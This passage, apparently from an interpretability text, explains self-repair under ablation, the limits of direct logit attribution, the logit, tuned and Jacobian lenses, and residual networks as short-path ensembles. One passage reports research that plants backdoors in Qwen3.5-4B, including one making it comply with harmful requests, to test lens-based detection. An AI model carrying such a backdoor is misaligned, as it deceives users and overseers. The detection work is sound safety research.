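In the Mary and John task, the name movers write "Mary" into the stream and head 10.7 partly suppresses it. Removing the name movers leaves less to suppress, so head 10.7 subtracts less, like head B in the example. McDougall and colleagues calculated each later head's share of the self-repair from the change in its direct effect. The two negative heads together accounted for 39%.

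The backup heads work differently. The name movers' output changes the backup heads' queries so that they attend less to the names. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend more to the names and copy them more strongly. When McDougall and colleagues removed only the "Mary" direction from the name movers' output, most backup heads hardly changed, so they must respond to some other part of that output rather than to how strongly the stream already predicts "Mary".

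### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair on a larger scale in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport someone plays, and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. On most prompts and in most layers, the layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since replacing a layer's output also removes information that later layers use.

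"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives examples in which a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was removed. The paper names this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers normally lowered the logit of the top prediction, but they lowered it less after the removal. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit.

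Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

### Repair by rescaling

Some self-repair doesn't involve a response from any component. If a head's output points the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter. The final normalization then divides by a smaller number, which increases everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for a head with nothing after it except the final normalization:

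change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S is the scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text and looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. Across many layers, rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough indication because self-repair varied enormously from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. They had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to get a usable average.

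They also traced part of the repair to a small number of neurons. In Llama-7B, the single most helpful neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Many of these neurons had been counteracting the head's effect and did so less when the head was removed, much like the negative heads. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens, so the repair doesn't seem to come from a fixed group of neurons.

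Rescaling matters less for a difference between two logits, because the difference is usually much smaller than either logit. In the example above, rescaling would add only 0.04 to a difference of 2.

### Does the model respond to damage?

Head B could follow the same rule in both runs, subtracting in proportion to what head A writes, so it doesn't need to detect that A is missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general works this way.

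In one experiment, researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' values step by step from normal to what they would be for the opposite answer, rather than deleting the neurons. For 68 of the 81 later components they tested, the contribution changed roughly in a straight line, whereas an emergency backup should stay flat at first and then switch on. In 52 of those 68, the contribution moved against the change in the main neurons. On the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also changed roughly in a straight line, all against the direction of the intervention.

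This is good evidence against a special emergency mechanism in the cases they tested, though they chose the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words about truth. It doesn't rule out backups, since a backup head that copies a name weakly in the normal run and more strongly as the name movers fade would also give a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure, but the measurements differ in two relevant ways. Rushing and Nanda measured a single logit, while Ahmad and colleagues measured a difference between logits. Rushing and Nanda also replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, which usually shortens the residual stream vector, whereas Ahmad and colleagues moved neurons toward their values for the opposite answer, which need not shorten it.

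In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated ten name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL and found that the model recovered 0.97 logits of the resulting loss. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 logits of the recovery, other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and normalization for most of the rest.

They then compared models of different sizes after removing 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each. Pythia-410M made up for the entire loss, but Pythia-12B still lost 0.38 logits. The larger model had less copy suppression that the removal could reduce, and its other heads responded less. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in the OPT models. At least on this task, ablation underestimates a head's direct contribution by less in larger models.

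### Attributions that cancel

Self-repair makes the total effect smaller than the direct effect. In an extreme case, a component has a large DLA but contributes almost nothing to the prediction. Janiak, Rager and colleagues found such a head in a small four-layer transformer (*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, 2023).

Janiak and colleagues measured how much of a head's output b was still in the stream x using the ratio (x · b) / ‖b‖². If b is (2, 0) and the stream is (2, 3), the ratio is 1. If a later head writes (−1.8, 0), the ratio falls to 0.1. For head 0.2, in the first layer, the ratio stayed at about 1 until the third layer, where attention reduced it to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of head 0.2's output. The researchers call this erasure. Its purpose may be to free up space in the stream once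 later layers have used the information.

The six heads read head 0.2's output and erase it. When Janiak and colleagues removed that output from the input to the six heads' values, the ratio stayed at 0.91. In the path expansion, the virtual heads that head 0.2 forms with these six heads therefore nearly cancel its direct contribution to the logits.

Direct logit attribution (DLA) lists the contributions of head 0.2 and its erasers separately. On ordinary text, their attributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasers undid about 61% of the head's apparent contribution. Someone who looked only at the largest positive attributions could easily mistake head 0.2 for an important part of the prediction.

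Janiak and colleagues wrote four prompts to demonstrate this. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". According to DLA, head 0.2 raised the logit of "bottom" relative to that of the runner-up, "top". When they gave the head input from unrelated texts instead, its attribution hardly changed, because its output happens to align with the unembedding of "bottom" on almost any text. The attributions of other heads that had scored highly changed a great deal in the same test.

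This is one head in a very small model, but high attributions can mislead in other settings too. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), which examines how models retrieve a fact from a long text, reports heads that add strongly to the right answer's logit, but mostly by attending to positions outside the relevant passage. Ablating these heads did about as little harm as ablating random ones.

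### Essential heads with no direct effect

DLA can also miss components that the prediction depends on. In the Mary and John circuit, the name movers attend to "Mary" because four earlier heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) steer their queries away from "John". These inhibition heads act through Q-composition, so they mainly affect where later heads attend, which DLA does not measure.

Several heads earlier in the circuit act at the second "John". Some attend to the first "John", and others are induction heads that attend to the token after it. None of them writes to the final position, so they have no direct effect on the prediction, but they supply the position information that the inhibition heads pass on. When Wang and colleagues changed that information in the outputs of these earlier heads, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they changed it in the inhibition heads themselves.

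The early layers of the Chinchilla model show the same pattern, with large total effects and almost no direct effect. Late components can show it too. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, found late heads in a Gemma model with a direct logit attribution of zero. Removing them still changed the model's preference between signs, because later MLP layers use their output.

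### A case where attribution and ablation agree

Attribution and ablation can also support the same explanation. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 97.5% of new ones. Apart from a few special markers, each token in its vocabulary represents placing one digit in one cell.

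Some of the Sudoku model's middle-layer heads attend mainly to one group of rows, columns or boxes. According to DLA, they lower the logits of digits already there, which the rules forbid repeating. If this is right, removing a head should make illegal moves in its group more likely. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested this on three heads by replacing their outputs with averages. The logits of illegal moves rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in each head's own group and fell slightly in a comparable group elsewhere.

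They also found 91 neurons in the last MLP layer that become active when only one digit is possible in a cell. By DLA, each adds about 3.0 to the logits of all nine digits for that cell. When they ablated the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill, the right digit's logit fell by 11.4, while a second cell with only one possible digit was barely affected. The 3.0 and 11.4 probably differ because the 3.0 comes from the neuron's output weights alone, while the 11.4 also depends on how active the neuron is.

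The agreement for the neurons is not very surprising, since only the final normalization and the unembedding follow the last MLP layer. The heads are a stronger test, because several layers come after them and could have compensated for their removal. But the comparison shows only that attribution and ablation agree on the direction of the effect and where it occurs. Kniazev and Fijalkow didn't check whether each head's direct effect was the same size as its total effect.

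### When to add an ablation

DLA is a good first step because one run covers every component, while ablation needs a separate run for each. DLA is enough to find which components write an answer into the stream, but not to show that the prediction depends on a component or to rule out that an earlier component matters. Large attributions with opposite signs are another reason to run an ablation, since one component may be erasing what the other wrote.

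If a component has a large DLA but ablating it has little effect, recalculating every component's DLA in the ablated run shows whether a suppressing head suppressed less, a backup compensated or the scale changed. Holding a suspected backup at its normal output, as Gong and colleagues did, then tests whether it was responsible. If a component has a small DLA but ablating it does a lot of harm, path patching can show which later component depends on it.

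Ablations can mislead too. Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the stream most, or holding the normalization scale fixed. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a common mistake in which the code zeroes part of an attention layer's output after the output matrix has mixed the heads together. The resulting effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

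Both methods also need varied prompts. Janiak and colleagues recommend using prompts with different right answers, so that a head that always favors "bottom" helps on some and hurts on others, and its apparent contribution tends to average out.

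## Can the intermediate layers be read as predictions?

Direct logit attribution applies the unembedding to one component's output. We can also apply the unembedding to the whole residual stream after any layer, which gives every token a score at that layer. Researchers call this kind of method a lens. The three main lenses differ in how they treat the layers they skip.

### The logit lens

The simplest is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). Let x_k be the stream after layer k at some position. The final vector is x_n = x_k + o_(k+1) + … + o_n. The logit lens sets the later outputs to zero and treats x_k as if it were the final vector:

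logit lens(x_k) = softmax(W_U norm(x_k))

Here norm is the model's final layer normalization. Apart from a change of scale, these logits are the sum of the direct logit attributions of everything up to layer k.

The architecture doesn't guarantee that the logit lens will give sensible results. A model could rotate the stream in one layer and have all later layers work with the rotated vectors. Its output would stay the same, but the lens would produce nonsense in the layers before the rotation. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the stream, so leaving it mostly unchanged is easy to learn. Training also penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones.

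nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, as it read the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later ones gave words of the right kind, and then better guesses. After "an aut", for example, some layers favored "oreceptor" before the model settled on "oregressive". By the middle of the network, the token that the model would finally choose was usually already near the top of the ranking. This suggested that a transformer forms a rough guess early and refines it.

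Some predictions appear much later. When a text repeated the words "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the last few layers. The model must have kept some information about the first "plasma" to copy it, but that information didn't look like a prediction at the position where the model had to predict the second one. nostalgebraist warned that the logit lens shows only part of what the activations contain.

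### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens works much worse on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, even with a version of the lens that keeps the model's last layer. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token was often the current token.

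The logit lens also favors certain tokens regardless of the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared the result with the average of the model's final probabilities. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

One cause of the logit lens's errors is that the later layers' outputs don't average to zero. If they lower some token's logit by 5 on every text, the lens always overstates that token. Outlier coordinates can also distort the result, because they are large in some layers and absent from others. Even without the outliers, the stream's statistics drift from layer to layer, so a direction that the final unembedding maps to one token may have a different use in earlier layers.

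### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, trains a small correction for each layer:

tuned lens(x_k) = softmax(W_U norm(A_k x_k + b_k))

The vector b_k makes up for what the later layers add on average, and the d × d matrix A_k translates from layer k's directions to the final layer's. With A_k = I and b_k = 0, this is the logit lens, which is where training starts. The model's own weights stay frozen. Training adjusts A_k and b_k to minimize the KL divergence from the model's final probabilities p to the lens's probabilities q:

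D(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p_v log(p_v / q_v)

where v runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Training takes only 250 steps, or about 65 million tokens, and fitting every layer of a model takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. It had consistently lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens, and it worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A lens they trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

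These intermediate predictions can be better than the final one. Belrose and colleagues put examples with wrong answers in the prompts of BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, and found that the tuned lens was more accurate at a layer a little before the middle than at the end. They also used changes in the predictions across layers to detect prompts containing an instruction to give a wrong answer. This method worked almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, but a standard method using only the middle layer's activations did about as well overall.

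### Does the model use what the tuned lens reads?

A trained map can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions in the stream that most affect the lens's output. They measured a direction's effect by replacing the stream's component along it with that component's average value and recording how much the output changed. After finding the direction with the largest effect, they repeated the search among directions at right angles to those already found.

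Next, they removed the same directions from the model's residual stream and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that strongly affected the lens but hardly affected the model.

The two effects could still push the output toward different tokens. A test of this in Pythia 160M replaced the stream's values along the ten most important directions with values from another text. The resulting changes in the lens's output and the model's output were more similar at later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

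These tests show that the tuned lens relies on information the model uses, but they don't show that the model has already computed the lens's prediction by that layer. The lens is trained to match the model's final output, which depends on the later layers. If an early layer contains enough information to predict that output, training pushes the lens to predict it, even if the model only computes it later.

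Suppose, for example, that a token's final logit is h + c, where h is a number in the residual stream at this position and c is a number that a later attention head adds from other positions. If c usually equals 3h in the training texts, the best linear prediction of the logit from h alone is 4h. But increasing h by 1 while holding c fixed raises the logit by only 1. A map fitted to predict the output from h would therefore include c's expected contribution before the attention head has added it.

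### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens measures the effect of a change instead of fitting a prediction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Consider one position first, and let F(x_k) be the sum of everything the later layers add there, so that x_n = x_k + F(x_k). If we change x_k by a small vector δ, the final vector changes by approximately

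(I + F′) δ

where F′ is the matrix of derivatives of F. The whole matrix, I + F′, is the Jacobian. Its entry in row a and column b is the change in coordinate a of the final vector per unit of change in coordinate b of x_k. The term I is the direct route along the stream, and F′ covers the routes through later layers.

A change at position i can also affect the final vector at a later position m, because attention heads can carry it there. Gurnee and colleagues average over all of these effects:

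J_k = average of ∂x_(n,m) / ∂x_(k,i) over prompts, positions i, and positions m ≥ i

They used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The average is one d × d matrix per layer, which takes the place of all the later layers:

Jacobian lens(x_k) = softmax(W_U norm(J_k x_k))

Setting J_k = I gives the logit lens again. The difference matters when a concept changes direction on its way through the model. Suppose that in layer k the direction (1, 0) stands for "Mars", and that later layers erase it and write (0, 1) instead. The unembedding reads "Mars" from coordinate 2. The later layers and the Jacobian are then

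| | F′, column 1 | F′, column 2 | I + F′, column 1 | I + F′, column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The logit lens gives "Mars" a score of 0 for the vector (1, 0). The Jacobian turns this vector into (0, 1), which gives "Mars" a score of 1.

Averaging the derivative over many prompts is meant to keep a direction's usual effect and remove effects specific to one text. The lens then applies this average to the entire vector x_k, although a derivative describes only small changes. This assumes that the effects are roughly linear and similar across texts.

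The published code differs slightly from the formula. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that the code sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and leaves out the first 16 positions of each prompt because their activations are atypical.

### What it finds, and where

Because J_k includes effects on later positions, a token with a high score won't necessarily appear next. Gurnee and colleagues describe the top tokens as words that the activation disposes the model to say, now or later. In one test, they asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top tokens changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" in successively higher layers. The lens gave "edly", the fragment Claude was about to write, only in the final layers.

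The lens gave this kind of result between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. Before that its output was mostly noise, and after that it gave the next token. The early noise could mean that the lens fails in those layers or that they contain nothing of this kind to read. To investigate, Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the stream changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the depth, it switched sharply from one country to the other. This measurement doesn't use the Jacobian lens, so the model itself does seem to change at that depth, but the earlier layers could still contain something that the lens fails to read.

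### Comparing the three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompts that require an intermediate word that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. In one prompt, the next token is "red" and the intermediate word is "Mars". The Jacobian lens produced "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also produced "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments below 58% of the depth. The tuned lens produced "red" from 38% of the depth onward.

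The Jacobian lens recovered the most intermediate words on all six kinds of prompts. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on questions that need two facts and on word associations, and larger on the other four. The tuned lens did worst, and it recovered almost nothing when the next token was a period or a line break, as expected from a method trained to predict the next token.

The tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's output and the Jacobian lens was the worst, behind even the logit lens in most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues see this as an advantage, since they designed the Jacobian lens to find intermediate steps. That is reasonable, but it means no single score can rank the three methods.

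In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix A_k was practically the identity, so nearly all of the lens's improvement over the logit lens there came from the bias b_k, which is the same for every text. A lower perplexity in those layers therefore doesn't show that the tuned lens has extracted more information about the particular text.

### What does an average derivative mean?

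Two mathematical accounts of the Jacobian lens disagree. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, connect it to least squares, the usual way of fitting a line to data. Let y = f(h), where h is the intermediate vector and y is the average of the final vectors at this and later positions. If h has a Gaussian distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

average of f′(h) = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

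The right side is the slope of the best linear fit, so the average Jacobian would be the best linear predictor of the future final vectors. Yan and colleagues attribute the lens's failure in early layers to two errors, one from the curvature of f and one from non-Gaussian activations. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrank toward the end of the model.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, partly because of their outliers. Another problem is that the theorem treats y as a function of h alone, but the final vector also depends on other positions. In the earlier example, the least-squares slope is 4 and the derivative is 1, even if h and c are both Gaussian. The theorem therefore can't establish that the Jacobian lens is the best linear predictor, and the lens's poor next-token predictions give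 little reason to think it is.

Ostrow and colleagues point out that an average Jacobian may not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. They ask which directions survive the averaging, and show that the strength of the lens's response to a direction v of length 1 is a product:

‖J_k v‖ = average size of the effect × consistency across positions × consistency across contexts

Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1. A direction with an average effect of 4 and consistencies of 0.5 and 0.5 gets a response of 1, while a direction with an effect of only 2 that is always the same gets a response of 2. If a direction raises a token's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the lens does not respond to it. The lens therefore responds more strongly to information that stays relevant for many tokens, such as a document's topic. Ostrow and colleagues confirmed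 in small artificial tasks that changing these factors changed the lens's response as predicted.

Yan and colleagues' measurements don't depend on their theorem. They found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians, so they tried building the lens from selected pairs only. They then counted the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate word was among the top ten tokens:

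| Position pairs used | Average count over six tasks |
| --- | --- |
| All | 18.71 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.14 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 17.07 |
| Different positions only | 15.02 |

Keeping only the strongest fifth of the pairs helped, which suggests that many of the others mostly add noise. However, the count rises when a lens shows the right word in more places, and showing irrelevant words doesn't lower it.

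### Tests by other researchers

Anthropic asked the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda concludes that the lens is useful but limited, and best for generating hypotheses about unusual behavior. Nanda and two collaborators reproduced several of the findings in Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 prompts. Nanda attributes most of the lens's advantage over the logit lens to its inclusion of later positions, since versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. The lens is also limited to concepts that match a single token, so it may miss a number like twenty-two in a model that gives each digit its own token.

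A replication on GPT-2 was much less favorable to the Jacobian lens. It compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens ranked it lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, with the remaining layer nearly tied. The small sample used to fit the lens may not explain the result. Increasing it from 30 sequences to 150 made almost no difference on GPT-2 small, and Gurnee and colleagues had found that 10 prompts were enough to beat the other two lenses at recovering intermediate words.

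The choice of test explains more. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that their lens is the worst at matching the next token, and the replication didn't test for words the model uses in intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead in GPT-2 small. That result is harder to dismiss, because the lens averages over effects on later positions, but words used in intermediate steps often never appear in the text. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The replication is good evidence against using the Jacobian lens to predict GPT-2's output, but it doesn't show whether the lens finds intermediate steps in models of that size.

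Results on a practical task are mixed too. Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviors switched on by a trigger. They then decoded the differences between the original and fine-tuned models into tokens, to find words naming the hidden behavior. For differences in activations, the Jacobian lens improved on the logit lens when the backdoor produced a fixed reply or a particular topic, but not when it made the model comply with harmful requests. For differences in weights, the Jacobian lens usually gave better rankings within single layers, but it also promoted the same irrelevant tokens in many layers, so the combined ranking rarely improved.

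A refined version, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, did better. It sorts similar activations into eight groups, averages the Jacobians within each group, and weights the groups by how well they reveal known intermediate steps. Combined with weight differences, it ranked a word naming the backdoor among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Unlike the original Jacobian lens, it needs example tasks with known intermediate steps.

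Nanda considers tools for reading a model's intermediate steps extremely useful as a backup to monitoring its written reasoning, but would treat an unexpected result from the Jacobian lens as some evidence, not proof.

### Decodable and used

Information is decodable if some method can extract it from the activations, and the model uses it if changing it would change what the model does. *PatchLens* (2026) warns against confusing the two when interpreting the logit lens, since later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token and may depend on information that doesn't appear as a top-ranked token.

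Gurnee and colleagues give an example of information that a model uses but the Jacobian lens doesn't show. When they asked Claude to continue a story in the past tense, it chose a word in the right tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top tokens as Claude read the story. "Past" did appear when they gave Claude the same story and asked when its events took place. So when the lens doesn't show a piece of information, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

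They also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a range of layers. Claude still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but the heaviest version of this ablation reduced its accuracy on questions that need two facts almost to zero. Some tasks therefore depend on the information that the lens reads, while others rely mostly on information outside it.

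In another experiment, researchers split Claude's representation of a concept into a part made of 16 lens directions, which accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They asked Claude to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and used one part or the other to swap its choice for a different item. Swapping the lens part put the new item among Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The size of a component in the residual stream is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the model's output.

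This test favors the lens somewhat, because its directions are chosen for their effect on words. Changing an intermediate step provides stronger evidence, because the word the researchers change is not the answer itself. To do this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the stream's coordinates along two lens directions and left the rest of the vector unchanged. For a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, one can swap "France" for another country and see whether the answer becomes that country's capital. Such swaps changed the answer as expected more often with the Jacobian lens than with either of the other lenses, in all three sizes of Claude they tested.

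Nanda considered whether the direction for "France" might overlap with the one for "Paris", so that changing the country would change the answer directly. If so, exchanging the capitals should work at least as well as exchanging the countries. In Claude's middle layers, exchanging the capitals worked less well, which supports a real intermediate step. In some of the prompts Nanda examined in Qwen, the two exchanges worked about equally well, so the evidence for a separate step is weaker there.

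## Does a deep transformer work as many short paths?

Path expansion splits a 12-layer attention-only model into trillions of paths, most of which go through at least ten heads. The model could still compute nearly all of its output through the short ones, in which case its depth would matter less than it seems to. Researchers first raised this possibility for the ResNets used in image recognition.

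### Counting the paths

A ResNet consists of blocks, each of which adds its output to the vector it receives. In a transformer, a block is an attention layer together with its MLP layer. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote out the sum in full. For two blocks it is

y = x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x))

Information can go through each block or around it, so n blocks give 2^n paths. The number that go through exactly k blocks is the binomial coefficient C(n, k), so most paths go through about half of the blocks. The network studied most closely in "Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" had 110 layers in 54 blocks, and over 95% of its paths went through 19 to 35 blocks.

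Veit and colleagues then deleted one block at a time from the trained network, leaving only the skip connection around it. Accuracy hardly changed, except for a modest drop when the block was one of the few that also shrink the image. Deleting any one layer from VGG reduced accuracy to chance, because VGG has no skip connections and the deletion breaks its only path. A ResNet keeps half of its paths when a block is deleted.

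Deleting more blocks, or shuffling their order, raised the error smoothly. With 10 of the 54 blocks deleted, the error was only around 20%. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, also get worse gradually as they lose members. Deletion mostly affects long paths. If we delete one block at random, a path through 5 of the 54 blocks survives 91% of the time, but a path through 27 survives only half the time.

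To find out which paths matter for training, they sent gradients backward along single paths. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. After multiplying by the number of paths of each length, almost all the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers. These make up only 0.45% of all paths. They also trained a new network with 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so that it learned mostly from short paths. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% for ordinary training.

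Other results from the same year are mixed. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports an error of 6.42% for a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block, compared with 6.61% for a 110-layer ResNet with as many parameters, which suggests that great depth is unnecessary for this task. But Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, argue that the balance shifts toward deeper paths as training proceeds, so short paths may not dominate throughout training.

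### Is it really an ensemble?

The members of an ensemble compute their outputs separately. For the paths to do so, f_2(x + f_1(x)) would have to equal f_2(x) + f_2(f_1(x)), which we can count on only if f_2 is linear. Take f_1(x) = x and f_2(x) = max(0, x − 1), which is a neuron with a threshold. At x = 1,

f_2(1 + 1) = 1, but f_2(1) + f_2(1) = 0

The paths produce an output only when both reach the second block together. Veit and colleagues themselves say that residual networks are not strict ensembles.

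Gradients do split exactly. If F_1′ and F_2′ are the blocks' matrices of derivatives, the derivative of the whole network is

(I + F_2′)(I + F_1′) = I + F_1′ + F_2′ + F_2′F_1′

with one term for each path. This makes the gradient measurement meaningful, but F_2′ still depends on everything that reached the second block, including the first block's output. A short gradient path is therefore not the same as a short computation.

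In an attention-only model with frozen attention patterns, the outputs split exactly too. *Attention is Not All You Need* uses such a split to show that without skip connections, the vectors at all positions become nearly identical, so the table of vectors approaches rank one. Attention averages the vectors, and as they become more similar, the attention weights become more even and average them further. The paper proves that the differences remaining after a layer are at most a constant times the cube of the differences before it. With a constant of 1, a difference of 0.1 would fall to at most 0.001 after one layer and 0.000000001 after two. Trained BERT, ALBERT and XLNet models collapsed this way when their skip connections were removed. With skip connections, the direct path always preserves the original differences.

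The paper also tested paths of different lengths in small attention networks trained to memorize labels, sort letters or find the outer points of a set. Paths through a single head had useful accuracy, while long paths did little better than guessing.

But a path expansion treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it can make a long computation look short. In the Mary and John circuit, for example, the output of a name mover head counts as a path through one head, although a chain of earlier heads determines where that head attends.

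### The rival account: iterative refinement

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, objected that the ensemble view doesn't explain how a block copes when its input changes. They proposed that successive blocks improve an estimate of the same features, so deleting a block gives the next one a slightly worse estimate rather than an unfamiliar kind of input. If so, the estimates should be right on average and become less noisy from block to block. In a 50-layer ResNet, this held in three of the four stages (groups of blocks working at the same image resolution), but the last stage tended to underestimate.

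Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, explained why training might produce such behavior. If a block adds a small output F(h) to the vector h, the loss L changes by approximately

L(h + F(h)) − L(h) ≈ F(h) · ∂L/∂h

Training lowers the loss, so it favors block outputs that point against the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector they are added to. Each block then takes something like a step of gradient descent, applied to that vector instead of the weights. "Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference" reports the expected negative dot product between output and gradient in all blocks, with a stronger effect in later ones. In some of the networks tested, the first few blocks changed the vector drastically, and deleting them ruined accuracy. Early blocks seem to build features that later blocks refine.

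The two accounts make similar predictions about most changes to a trained network:

| Change | Many short paths | Iterative refinement | Strict chain of steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete a block | Mild harm: half the paths remain | Mild harm: the estimate is a little worse | Breaks the network |
| Swap two neighbors | Milder harm: only the quarter of paths that use both blocks change | Mild harm if both refine the same features | Breaks the network |
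| Repeat a block | No reason to expect a gain | May improve the estimate further | Breaks the network |

Deleting and swapping blocks can provide evidence against a strict chain, but it can't distinguish between the other two views. Repeating a block is a better test. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of a 110-layer ResNet an extra 20 times. The activations exploded until the researchers scaled down the block's output. With that correction, accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%. This is weak support for refinement, because there were only about 51 such images and the loss on the test set got worse.

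### Deleting and swapping blocks in language models

Belrose and colleagues, whose tuned lens also suggests gradual refinement, repeated the deletion experiment on a transformer. Only the first block was crucial, and deleting any other block made almost no visible difference to perplexity.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted blocks and swapped neighboring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, and models with more blocks were more robust. Swaps did less harm than deletions. But changing the first block was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two in Pythia. Some of the robustness may come from later components that compensate for the damage, and GPT-2's training with dropout may have helped.

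To explain why the ends differ from the middle, Lad and colleagues proposed four overlapping stages:

1. Detokenization: early blocks combine nearby tokens into words and names. Attention to the previous five tokens is highest here.
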